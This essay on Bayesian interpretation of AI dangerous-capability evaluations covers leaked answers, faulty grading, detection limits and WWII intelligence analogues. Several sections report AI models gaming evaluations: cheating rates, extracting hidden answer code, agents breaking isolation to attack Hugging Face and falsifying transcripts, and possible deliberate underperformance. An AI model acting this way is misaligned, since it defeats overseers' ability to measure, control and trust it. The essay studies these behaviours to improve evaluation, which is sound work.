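In a reply to Hume that Earman reprints in *Hume's Abject Failure*, Price argued that we rightly believe reports of very improbable events all the time. A newspaper that gets a lottery result wrong one time in ten is far more likely to be wrong than any particular ticket is to win. Hume's maxim would absurdly imply that nobody should ever believe the published number.

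Bayes' rule shows why Price was right about lotteries. Suppose a lottery has 10,000 tickets, and a newspaper that reports the winner correctly 90% of the time prints number 79. The chance that 79 won and the newspaper reported it correctly is 1/10,000 × 0.9, or 0.00009. For the report to be false, another number must have won (0.9999), the newspaper must have made a mistake (0.1), and it must have printed 79 rather than any of the other 9,998 wrong numbers (1/9,999). The chance of all three is 0.00001. The report is therefore nine times as likely to be true as false, however many tickets there are.

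But Earman shows that Price was wrong to go further and claim that an event's improbability never matters if the witness is honest. Suppose an urn holds one white ball and 999 black ones, and an honest witness who misjudges colour one time in ten says that the white ball was drawn. The probability that this is true is only 1 in 112. Improbability matters here because a mistake about a black ball always produces a report of "white", whereas a mistake about a lottery could produce any of thousands of numbers.

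Millican's corrected version of the maxim covers both cases. One should compare the prior probability of the event with the probability of a false report of that particular event, rather than with the probability that the source is wrong about something.

Most capability tests end in a pass or a fail, so they resemble the urn. An evaluator can make a test more like the lottery by requiring an answer that an error would almost never produce. If the task is to obtain a random 20-digit key from a protected computer, neither lucky guessing nor careless marking will produce the right digits. The main exception, which Price also saw, is an error that favours a particular answer. He would readily believe that number 1500 was the first drawn in a lottery, but he would hesitate over number 1, because a person making up a story to impress people might well choose it. Similarly, if somebody has left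 the key in a file that the model can read, the model can give exactly the right digits without breaking into anything.

### Telepathy, and what striking results make more probable

The physicist E. T. Jaynes applied Bayes' rule to a much more extreme result in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook on probability. In the experiment, Gloria Stewart guessed cards 37,100 times, with a one in five chance of being right each time. Luck alone would have given her about 7,420 correct guesses, with a standard deviation of 77. The experimenters reported 9,410, almost 26 standard deviations above that.

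If luck and telepathy were the only possible explanations, the likelihood ratio in favour of telepathy would be about 10¹³⁶, and anyone whose prior wasn't absurdly small would become nearly certain of it. Jaynes still did not believe in telepathy, because he thought each of several other explanations was more probable to begin with and would produce the reported score about as easily. These included mistakes in the records, a hidden mirror, leaving out the days when the subject did badly, and outright fraud. He called all of them "deception", whether or not anyone intended it.

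Jaynes put his prior for telepathy at one in 10¹⁰. If the prior for deception was one in a thousand, deception was ten million times as likely as telepathy before the test. The score practically eliminates luck but leaves that ratio unchanged, so deception is now close to certain. The probability of telepathy has risen a thousandfold, to one in ten million, and a still higher score would not change either probability.

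The same shift takes place in the example of the hacking tests with a shared flaw.

| | Before testing | After one positive | After two positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability present | 1% | 15% | 17% |
| Ability absent, shared flaw | 4% | 68% | 83% |
| Ability absent, no shared flaw | 95% | 17% | 0.2% |

The second positive makes an isolated false alarm very unlikely, but nearly all of the probability that explanation loses goes to the flaw. The panel would learn more by looking for the flaw directly. If an inspection after the first positive could rule out the flaw, the probability of the ability would rise from 15% to 48%. If the inspection would miss the flaw one time in ten, finding nothing would still raise the probability to about 39%. If the inspection found the flaw, the positive result would no longer be evidence of the ability, and the probability would return to 1%.

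Jaynes and a colleague developed a method of analysing signals that improved resolution by orders of magnitude, and at first other researchers did not believe them. Jaynes thought those researchers would have accepted a claim of a 50% improvement at once. Free software eventually persuaded the doubters, because they could run it on data they chose themselves, which ruled out deception as an explanation.

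His argument can also mislead. He recalled that educated people in the eighteenth century dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky as folklore, until scientists examined fragments that fell at Laigle, France, in 1803. "Somebody made a mistake" is nearly always a possible explanation, so it needs its own probability, which should fall when people look for the mistake and don't find it.

### Updating trust in the test

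So far we have treated the test's error rates as fixed. In practice, evaluators are unsure how good a test is, and a surprising result is a reason to doubt it. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) studies how results from imperfect instruments can confirm a hypothesis. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares Bovens and Hartmann's approach with one by the philosopher Erik Olsson. Both approaches update belief in the claim and trust in its source together.

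In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random. Let *h* be the prior probability of the ability, *r* the probability that the test is reliable, and *a* the probability that an unreliable test comes out positive. After a positive result,

P(ability) = h(r + (1 − r)a) / (hr + (1 − r)a)

P(test reliable) = hr / (hr + (1 − r)a)

With *r* at 85% and *a* at one third, the test has the same rates as in the example, 90% and 5%. A positive result again raises the probability of the ability from 1% to 15%, and it lowers trust in the test from 85% to about 15%. A negative result would have raised that trust to 89%. It is therefore reasonable to trust a test less when it contradicts a well-founded belief. But the 15% probability of the ability already includes this loss of trust, so an evaluator who discounts the result again because it is surprising counts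 the prior twice.

*Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* (McGrew, 2025) shows that a witness who lost credibility by reporting something improbable can regain it when an independent witness agrees. In the example, a positive result from a second, independent test brings trust in the first back up to 72%.

If the developer only repeats the first test, the probability after two positives is 34%. That lies between the 77% for independent tests and the 17% for tests with a shared flaw, because an unreliable test in this model gives random results, which repetition tends to expose. A leaked answer key would produce the same wrong result every time. The value of a rerun therefore depends on which kind of fault the evaluators suspect.

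Olsson's model allows every degree of reliability, from a source that is always right to one that is always wrong, so a positive result can, strangely, count as evidence against the ability. For example, someone might give the ability a 1% chance and think the test is right about two thirds of the time, but be very unsure of that figure. (Formally, the probability density rises in a straight line from zero reliability to perfect reliability.) If this person updates after each result, their probability rises to 2.0% after one positive and stays there after a second. By then the two surprises have pushed the estimated reliability below one half, so a third positive lowers the probability to 1.4%.

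This happens because the person updates on one result at a time. If the same person considers all three results together, starting from the original beliefs, the probability rises to 2.0%, 2.9% and 3.9%. Merdes and colleagues note that updating on one report at a time ignores the link that each report creates between the claim and the source's reliability. This makes the final belief depend on the order of the reports, which they find hard to defend as rational. Evaluators should therefore keep every result and redo the whole calculation when a new one arrives.

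In their judgement, neither model solves the underlying problem of learning from a source while using one's own uncertain beliefs to judge it. Where possible, it is better to check a test against known outcomes, as manufacturers do with pregnancy tests. For a dangerous ability, that means trying the test on models that certainly have a similar but harmless ability and on models that certainly lack it.

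### Why a prior should never be zero

Prior odds of zero stay at zero whatever likelihood ratio multiplies them, so no evidence can change the mind of a person who starts there. The same is true of a prior probability of 100%. The statistician Dennis Lindley called the advice to avoid such priors "Cromwell's rule", after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to consider that it might be mistaken.

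Earman accuses Hume of breaking this rule. He reads Hume as holding that uniform experience makes a law of nature certain, so an exception has zero probability. Physicists don't reason that way. They have never seen a proton decay, yet they pay for experiments to look for it. Price argued that even a million identical results leave some chance that the next will differ. Under Bayes's assumptions, the chance of a first exception after *n* uniform results is 1 in *n* + 2. If 50 models have failed at a task, the next one has about a 2% chance of succeeding. Even that estimate assumes that all the models are alike. Price warned against arguing from past cases when the circumstances have changed, and gave the example of a king of Siam who refused to believe that water froze in Europe.

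Enough evidence can in principle overcome any prior above zero. Charles Babbage, the computing pioneer, argued in 1838 that enough independent witnesses could establish any event, however improbable. Earman adds that the witnesses need not be right more often than wrong, as long as each is more likely to report the event if it happened than if it did not. With independent tests like the one in the example, two positive results raise a prior of 1% above 50%. A prior of one in a million takes five, and one in a trillion takes ten.

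But truly independent tests are hard to find, so an extremely small prior may work much like a prior of zero. Earman does not believe in alien abductions, however many people report them, because he thinks films and news stories have shaped their accounts. He says physical evidence, such as pieces of a flying saucer, would sway him.

### "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence"

People often quote this slogan, which the astronomer Carl Sagan made famous, when a result looks too surprising to be true. Richard Carrier, a historian who defends it on his blog, reads it as a consequence of Bayes' rule: a claim with a very low prior needs strong evidence before it becomes more probable than not. Read that way, the slogan is correct. With a prior of 1%, the evidence must have a likelihood ratio above 99. One positive result from the example test has a ratio of 18, which is too low,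 but two independent positives have a combined ratio of 324, which is enough. In this sense, two ordinary tests with different weaknesses can supply "extraordinary" evidence that a spectacular score on one doubtful test can't.

People misapply the slogan when they ignore evidence because it is too weak to establish a claim. A result that raises the probability that the model has the ability from 1% to 15% makes the estimated risk of releasing it much larger, even though it doesn't establish that the model has the ability.

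It also goes wrong when people use it to reject a result they haven't examined. Meehl and Scriven made this complaint in *Compatibility of Science and ESP*, a reply to a critic who had invoked Hume to suggest that telepathy researchers were frauds. They compared him to someone who called the physicists Michelson and Morley liars because their results did not fit the theory of the day. Meehl and Scriven were right about the principle, though Jaynes's calculation shows that suspicion of the telepathy results was reasonable. Reasonable suspicion differs from such dismissal in that the sceptic names possible errors, gives them probabilities and accepts what an investigation finds.

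Statisticians have had a similar argument. Andrew Gelman discusses a survey in which 56% of the children of the most attractive parents were girls, against 48% for other parents. After a correction for the number of comparisons, the data alone seemed to give a 90% probability that attractive parents are more likely to have daughters. But other known influences change the proportion of girls by less than half a percentage point, and taking that into account lowered the probability to about 60%. A commenter objected that using prior beliefs to weigh evidence is confirmation bias. Gelman replied that he had never suggested ignoring data.

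An evaluation team can address the commenter's worry by reporting the likelihood ratio separately from the prior. Forensic experts often do this with DNA matches, as Fenton and Neil describe in *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence* (2021). The team could report that a result is 18 times as probable if the model has the ability as if it lacks it, and list the test faults it allowed for. An expert with a prior of 1% and another with a prior of 10% would then reach 15% and 67% from the same report. They would still disagree, but neither could pass off prior doubt about the ability as a criticism of the test.

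Sceptics can show that they are using the slogan fairly by saying before the test what result would raise their estimate to 50%. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that the model has the ability might say that two positives from unrelated tests would be enough, or one positive from a test with a false-alarm rate below 0.9%. A sceptic who can't name any such result has in effect set the prior to zero.

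## What makes evaluation results wrong, in either direction

A 5% false-alarm rate comes from particular faults, such as a leaked answer or a grader that accepted a wrong one. Each fault can produce a positive result when the model lacks the ability, and each would leave evidence that a real ability would not. Evaluators can therefore look for the fault instead of arguing about whether the result is plausible. Other faults hide an ability that the model has.

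### Leaked answers

Models learn from public text, which may include the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company found such a leak. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real programming problems from public software projects, whose developers published the fixes long ago. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden checks required a detail that the problem description didn't mention, and the model recalled that detail from the software's release notes in its written reasoning.

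OpenAI then had another model question three leading models about each problem for up to 15 turns, to draw out details it had not given them. All three reproduced the original fix or the problem's exact wording for some tasks, and one did so when given only the task's reference number, after which OpenAI stopped reporting the score.

Leaked test material inflates scores. The usual check is to test the model on new problems of similar difficulty, as OpenAI did for Astra. Evaluators can also include impossible problems, since a model that "solves" one has either seen the answer or cheated.

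Using new problems does not prevent leaks during the test itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found models looking up published solutions online. In one case, CAISI had accidentally left an answer in a file the models could read. Evaluators have to search the test environment for such leaks.

### Faulty grading

Large tests need automatic grading, and an automatic grader can only check for a sign of success. On one of CAISI's private hacking benchmarks, models had to exploit a particular flaw, and the grader checked for an effect on the target computer. Several models produced the effect without using the flaw. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, call this "grader gaming" and report that at least 4.8% of the runs on that benchmark succeeded by cheating. Several models exploited the same few faulty tasks, so a second model's pass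 would not have independently confirmed the first's.

A bad grader can also lower scores. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the solution, and others checked for features that the problem description didn't mention. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too, and acknowledged that such flaws can distort the case for a model's safety.

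To catch errors in both directions, experts can read a sample of passes and failures and judge, without seeing the grader's verdict, whether the model did what the task was designed to test.

### Tasks easier than the real thing

A model can pass a fair, correctly graded test and still be unable to cause harm. For example, the practice target may be undefended, and the model may have advance information that the target contains a flaw. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a strong reasoning score does not establish that a model can plan or execute reliably, and that a dangerous-capability result matters only if the ability transfers to real tools and conditions. It also points out that several moderate abilities can be effective in combination, so testing skills separately may understate the danger.

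*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measured one part of this gap by comparing the prompts in two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. But most of those queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attackers' prompts that could be used to measure that difference.

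Evaluators can make the task more realistic in stages, for example by removing hints and adding defenders. If performance collapses at the first change, the original score depended on the simplification that the change removed.

### Models that cheat

A model can also pass a test by breaking the rules, as METR (2026) found when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

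When METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, it estimated Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours. When it left them out, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, which is beyond what the tasks can measure reliably. METR considered none of these figures robust. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other models and had not reached the Critical level for AI self-improvement. That conclusion was reasonable, but it depended heavily on what METR would have expected without its own test.

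Several organisations measured cheating by AI models in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defined cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that was outside a task's scope or against its rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five models in its hacking tests tried to cheat, and The Decoder, a technology news site, published the rates. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects other results, including one from METR and one from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report the rates that the security company Gray Swan released for 25 scenarios.

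| Test | Model | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI hacking tasks | GPT-5.4 | Runs with an attempt to cheat | 14.1% |
| AISI hacking tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | Runs with an attempt to cheat | 12.6% |
| AISI hacking tasks | GPT-5.5 | Runs with an attempt to cheat | 11.4% |
| AISI hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | Runs with an attempt to cheat | 9.1% |
| AISI hacking tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | Runs with an attempt to cheat | 7.8% |
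| Early version of METR's MirrorCode | Claude Opus 4.6 | Runs with an attempt to cheat | about 80% |
| Cursor's review of SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 Max | Successes that retrieved a known fix | 63% |
| Gray Swan scenarios | GPT-6.2 Astra | Overall cheating rate | 0.8% |
| Gray Swan scenarios | Claude Fable 5.2 | Overall cheating rate | 4.1% |
| Gray Swan scenarios | Grok 4.7 | Overall cheating rate | 50.9% |
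| Gray Swan scenarios | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Overall cheating rate | 62.8% |

These rates measure different things. Many attempts fail, and those don't inflate a score. Cursor's figure is the most directly useful for interpreting a score. If a model with that habit scored 80%, it would have worked out the answer itself on only about 30% of the tasks, though it might have been able to solve some of the others itself too.

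Cheating rates also vary too much between models for an evaluator to assume that one model's rate applies to another. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's ability and its cheating rate, and Rogero describes the evidence on that relationship as mixed. AISI thinks training methods strongly influence the rate.

Asking the model whether it cheated doesn't work well. In AISI's experiments, models did not reliably admit cheating, described it as wrong less than half the time, and often left it out of their written reasoning. AISI therefore has people read the records of its runs before it publishes an ability result. As far as AISI knows, undetected cheating has not inflated those results. When reviewers find a shortcut, the evaluators can close it and rerun the task, which a model with the ability should still complete.

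### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents (copies of its models) from one another and from the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their main motive appeared to be learning how the scorer worked.

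Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to use could not be exploited. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198.

Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without doing the tasks. They kept looking for a way to fool OpenAI's scorer because they wrongly believed it would also check how they had obtained the flags. An agent that submitted its flag would have received credit for an exploit it never wrote, and the score would have been a false alarm.

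OpenAI says that the break-in did not improve the agents' scores, but those scores would have been useless as a measure of ability anyway. An agent could have passed with a forged flag, or failed because it gave up its own task to help the others, as some did.

The incident also showed a weakness in reviewing transcripts, the main check on cheating. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The changes it found were small tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler changes, so reviewers need records that the model cannot alter.

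Although the scores were useless, the break-in was strong evidence of a different ability. ExploitGym tests whether one agent can exploit a flaw that the task specifies. In the incident, agents chose their own targets, found flaws in the live systems of two companies and shared the work. METR judged that the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, so a test of isolated agents would not have revealed what the group could do.

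OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". CSIS relates it to both dangerous capability and misalignment, meaning a model behaving in ways its developers did not intend. Epoch AI, a research group, says the attack exploited at least three previously unknown flaws, but argues that the models' skill should not have surprised anyone because earlier benchmarks and expert assessments had pointed to it. On that view, the incident should change beliefs about what agents will do without instructions more than about what they can do.

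In a less serious incident, AISI accidentally set a model an impossible task. The model tried to reach AISI's test systems by running code on an outside service, and this set off a security alert. Impossible tasks are useful for catching models that cheat, but evaluators who set them need strong containment.

### Why a capable model can fail a test

Weak elicitation is the simplest reason a test underestimates a model. The model may lack a tool that any real user would give it, or lose marks for putting its answer in the wrong format. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Evaluators can have a second team, with more time and better tools, try to beat the first result. If that team gets a higher score, the first result was too low; otherwise the first result becomes more credible, though a later user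 may still find a better method.

Too few attempts can also hide an ability. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skill, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) examined a related problem, AI agents that sometimes do irreversible damage during a task. The most capable model in the study caused damage on only one of 20 tasks, and in only 16% of runs of that task. At that rate, an evaluator would need 18 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing the damage at least once.

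A refusal can look like inability if a grader marks both as failures. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for dangerous-capability tests, separately measures what a model knows, how well it resists harmful requests, and how harmful its answers are when it responds. A model may refuse nearly every request and still give usable help on the few it answers. Developers can test a version of the model that rarely refuses to distinguish refusal from inability. OpenAI gave METR such a version of Sol.

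A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. METR observed that Sol often reasoned about being in an evaluation. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists deliberate underperformance as a serious, unresolved objection to an argument that a model is too poor at stealth to cause harm. It also lists the objection that tools, memory and accumulated context might give a deployed model skills that the tested one lacked.

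Repeating the test does little to expose deliberate failure, since the model can fail every time. One warning sign is that a model does well on harmless tasks but poorly on dangerous ones that need the same skills. Refusals or a real gap in knowledge could also cause this pattern, so it is a reason to investigate rather than proof. A model that hid its ability consistently across related tasks would not show the pattern at all.

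### Why absence is hard to show

All these faults make a failed test weaker evidence than a successful one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on a model's abilities. A model that succeeds at a task can do at least that much, but one that fails might still succeed under different conditions.

Chance adds a further limit, even when the test has no faults. Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt. The probability that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

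(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 100 failures in 100 attempts, the true success rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, a persistent attacker who made another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Kaur applied this arithmetic to safety benchmarks. AdvBench, a widely used one, has 520 prompts, so a perfectly clean result still allows a harm rate of 0.57%. Suppose a model with a dangerous ability would reveal it on one prompt in 1,000, and a model without it never would. The capable model would have a 59% chance of answering all 520 prompts without revealing the ability. Someone who had thought it 60% likely that the model had the ability should therefore lower that estimate only to about 47% after a clean result. An evaluator would need about 3,000 prompts to reduce the chance of missing the ability to 5%. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed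 had 2,100.

The real upper bound is often higher, because many prompts are variations on the same few templates. If prompts come in families of 25 and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction makes 520 prompts equivalent to about 150 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 2%.

Benchmarks work well for common behaviour but badly for rare behaviour, so Kaur does not dismiss them entirely. If the ability would show up on one prompt in 100, 299 prompts are enough to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

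A more accurate test can provide more evidence than a larger one. Suppose a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of models that have an ability and 10% of models that lack it. One failed campaign then divides the odds that a model has the ability by nine, which would take thousands of benchmark prompts if the behaviour were rare. But if the campaign also gets alarming output from 85% of models that lack the ability, one failure divides the odds by only 1.5. To learn how often a campaign detects the ability, evaluators need a positive control, a model known to have it. Kaur says developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the ability in them.

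*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, sets out formal rules for claiming that a model lacks a dangerous capability. An evaluator chooses the highest acceptable success rate, then checks whether there are enough trials to show that the true rate is lower. One of their methods checks the evidence after each trial and stops as soon as it is strong enough, which takes up to 40% fewer trials on average when the ability is absent. They also correct for testing many abilities at once, because the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of claims. When they applied their tests to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited negative findings had too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims.

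Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model how such misses accumulate as AI improves. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and assume that tests never give false alarms. The estimate of a model's danger is the highest level that any test has detected, so it can be too low but never too high. If the tests have a constant sensitivity *k* along the scale, the chance that they have detected a model crossing a threshold is

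1 − e^(−*kd*)

where *d* is how far the model has gone past the threshold. Say that one unit of *d* is the progress between two generations of models (the numbers are invented). With a sensitivity of 2, the tests have an 86% chance of detecting the crossing by the time the model is a full generation past the threshold. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the chance is only 39%.

At the threshold, *d* is zero and so is the chance of detection. In this model, developers who wait for a positive result therefore always act late, and the delay is longest where tests are weakest. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing investment between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. Real tests also give false alarms, which the model leaves out.

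### How much each kind of test can prove

The likelihood ratio of a positive result depends on how many possible errors the test fails to rule out. The ranking below is for the claim that a model could do the harmful task in practice, or help someone do it. The ratios are rough judgements rather than measurements.

| Kind of test | Main alternative explanations of a positive result | Plausible likelihood ratio |
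|---|---|---|
| Public question benchmark | Leaked answers, or knowledge that people can't use | 2 to 5 |
| Expert probing | Convincing help that doesn't work, or that most models would give | 3 to 10 |
| Automated tasks without transcript review | Cheating or faulty grading | 5 to 20 |
| Controlled trial with people | Chance, or tasks easier than the real one | 10 to 30 |
| New private tasks with transcript review | Cheating that reviewers missed | 20 to 100 |
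| Working demonstration that outsiders have reproduced | Hidden human help, or an unusually weak target | 100 or more |

At least 4.8% of runs on CAISI's private hacking benchmark succeeded by cheating, so one unreviewed pass on a similar test could support a likelihood ratio of at most about 20. The ratio for a controlled trial follows from its design. If a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist, a positive result has a ratio of 16.

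Trials also measure how much a model adds to what existing tools allow. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should focus on this added capability. Measuring it through trials is especially valuable in biology, where people have to carry out the work. But a small trial that finds no benefit is only weak evidence that there is none. The Active Site trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. With that chance and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a negative result would reduce the odds of a benefit that large by only about a third.

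If the prior is 1%, the evidence needs a likelihood ratio above 99 to make the capability more likely than not, and only a working demonstration can be expected to provide that. Leaked answers, faulty grading and easy tasks all depend on the test environment. Other people can try a working product on a real system, where there is no answer file or grader to exploit.

Even when a model appears to have demonstrated a dangerous capability, an expert may have supplied the crucial step, or the target may have been badly configured. A second team can check by examining the record of human contributions and testing the model's output on another copy of the target. In Kaur's formula, the likelihood ratio for a reproduced finding is one divided by the probability of a false positive, so the ratio rises with each alternative explanation the second team makes less likely. The lack of a demonstration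 is much weaker evidence, since a capable model may have had too little time or the wrong tools.

### Whether developers' reports justify their conclusions

In 2025 critics complained that developers reported high scores on dangerous-capability tests and then called their models safe without explaining why the scores didn't indicate danger. OpenAI, for example, reported that its models matched or beat experts on most of its biology tests but classified the models as just below its High threshold. It didn't say what result would have changed that judgement. A low score on a sensitive test can support a claim of safety by itself, but after a high score a developer needs to identify what the model still cannot do and show that this limitation prevents the harm.

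The criticism still holds for some developers' work in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that leading companies had published fuller safety frameworks, but these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. It credited Anthropic with strong elicitation in its tests of autonomous research and misaligned behaviour, so the related complaint about weak elicitation no longer applies equally to every company. The criticism is also weaker when a developer accepts that its model has a dangerous ability, as OpenAI did with Astra's hacking skills, because the case for release then depends on the developer's safeguards.

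Kaur's preliminary review of nine public disclosures, some of them older, found only one measure of harmful output reported with exact counts of both harmful results and trials. None of the disclosures gave the information needed to judge whether the trials were independent.

Developers have good reason to withhold the questions and answers from detailed biology or hacking tests, since publishing them could help attackers, though outside reviewers could still examine them in confidence. That risk doesn't justify withholding the number of trials, the detection rate on a positive control or the score that would have changed the decision. METR was franker in its account of Sol. It gave all three estimates, explained why none was reliable and named the other evidence behind its conclusion.

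## Warnings that experts thought impossible

Intelligence services sometimes receive reports of things that their experts think cannot exist. For the older cases, archives show what people believed beforehand, what evidence they had, how much of it they discounted and who turned out to be right. The British cases from the Second World War most resemble a dispute over an AI test, because people were arguing about what was technically possible.

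### Knickebein

In June 1940 R. V. Jones, a physicist in British air intelligence, concluded that the Germans had a system of radio beams, called Knickebein, that could guide bombers to a target in the dark. The beams would be little more than half a mile wide over London. Britain's air defences worked well by day but were almost useless at night.

Jones told the story in a 1947 lecture, which the CIA reprinted with notes as *Scientific Intelligence*. A German document mentioned radio navigation for blind bombing, prisoners spoke of Knickebein by name, and an intercepted message indicated that one bomber force carried the equipment. The British already knew what radios those bombers had, so they could estimate the beams' frequencies.

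A leading authority on radio waves, given the same facts, said Jones must be wrong because a beam of such short wavelength could not bend far enough round the earth to reach a bomber over England. He offered another explanation, which Jones thought the evidence ruled out. Officials nearly cancelled the flight to look for the beams, but Churchill ordered the search to continue. On the night of 21 June, an RAF aircraft found the beams in the expected place and on the expected frequencies.

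The British started work on jamming before the flight confirmed that the beams existed. When the night Blitz began in August, they had enough jammers to disrupt the beams, and many bombs meant for London fell in open country.

Even someone who trusted the expert should have wanted the flight. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there was a 90% chance his argument was sound and the beams were impossible, and that if it was flawed, there was a 50% chance the beams existed. The probability of beams before considering the other evidence is then 5%. If the combined evidence from the document, the prisoners and the message was 20 times as likely with real beams as without them, the probability rises to 51%. One aircraft could settle the question in a night, so a probability far below 51% would have justified sending it.

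Jones concluded from this and later episodes that a technical expert is one more source, who reports on the laws of nature and can be wrong like any agent or prisoner. He thought that when an expert's opinion conflicts with the other evidence, the intelligence officer should first recheck that evidence. If it still looks sound, the officer should question the expert's evidence just as closely. For instance, an officer could have asked the radio authority whether anyone had measured reception at that distance and height. Jones thought the final word should go to independent scientists with experience of intelligence.

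The rule suited Jones, who had wanted an independent scientific intelligence organisation and failed to get one. In his lecture, he describes British experts as repeatedly wrong about new German weapons, but he doesn't say how often they were right.

### The Oslo report and the V-2

In November 1939 the British naval attaché in Oslo received an anonymous report on German weapons research. *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of the British official history, lists some of the report's contents: two kinds of radar, rockets steadied by gyroscopes, and an experimental station at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast. According to the chapter, the main objection to the report was that one man could not know so much unless the Germans had briefed him to deceive the British.

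Wide knowledge fits both a hoax and a well-placed insider. But a hoaxer has little reason to give away secrets that the enemy doesn't yet know, so confirming such secrets would suggest an insider. The British later confirmed both radars and dismantled one in a raid on the French coast in 1942. Jones used a detail in the report about measuring a bomber's distance to anticipate another German guidance system, and the British jammed it the first time the Germans relied on it. Each confirmation should have raised trust in the claims that nobody had yet checked, including the one about rockets. Yet British intelligence had more urgent problems, heard almost nothing more about the rockets for three years, and did not pursue them.

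Agents began to report rocket trials in December 1942. In April 1943 the War Office circulated a warning, and the government put Duncan Sandys, a junior minister, in charge of an investigation. In June aerial photographs of Peenemünde showed objects that looked like rockets about 38 feet long. On 26 June the internal *Air Scientific Intelligence Interim Report on German Long-range Rockets* (National Archives, 1943) concluded that the rocket was real "beyond doubt of 'planting'".

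Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, disagreed. At a Defence Committee meeting on 29 June, he argued that the Germans would hardly spend so much effort on such an unwieldy weapon. They had left the objects at Peenemünde uncovered, which suggested to him a hoax to hide something else, possibly a flying bomb.

A photograph could not settle this, because a dummy rocket would look the same. Sandys replied that a hoax would invite the British to bomb Peenemünde, which would be absurd if the station was valuable. Jones had evidence that it was, from a circular about petrol coupons that a clerk in the German Air Ministry had sent to research stations. The circular apparently listed the stations in order of importance, and Peenemünde came above some that the British knew to be important. The clerk could not have expected the British to see it. The circular did not mention rockets, but it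 made a hoax much less likely.

Much of the scepticism rested on a mistake about the rocket's fuel. British experts mostly assumed solid fuel, and from the size of the objects they calculated an enormous weight. The same mistake led Cherwell to judge the weapon impracticable.

| Date | Source of the estimate | Total weight | Warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1943 | War Office paper | 9.5 tons | 1.25 tons |
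| May 1943 | Sandys | 70 tons | up to 10 tons |
| 26 June 1943 | Air Scientific Intelligence | 40–80 tons | not given |
| 28 June 1943 | Sandys | 60–100 tons | 2–8 tons of explosive |
| Before the attacks of September 1944 | Jones | 12 tons | 1 ton |
| Actual V-2 | | nearly 13 tons | just under 1 ton |

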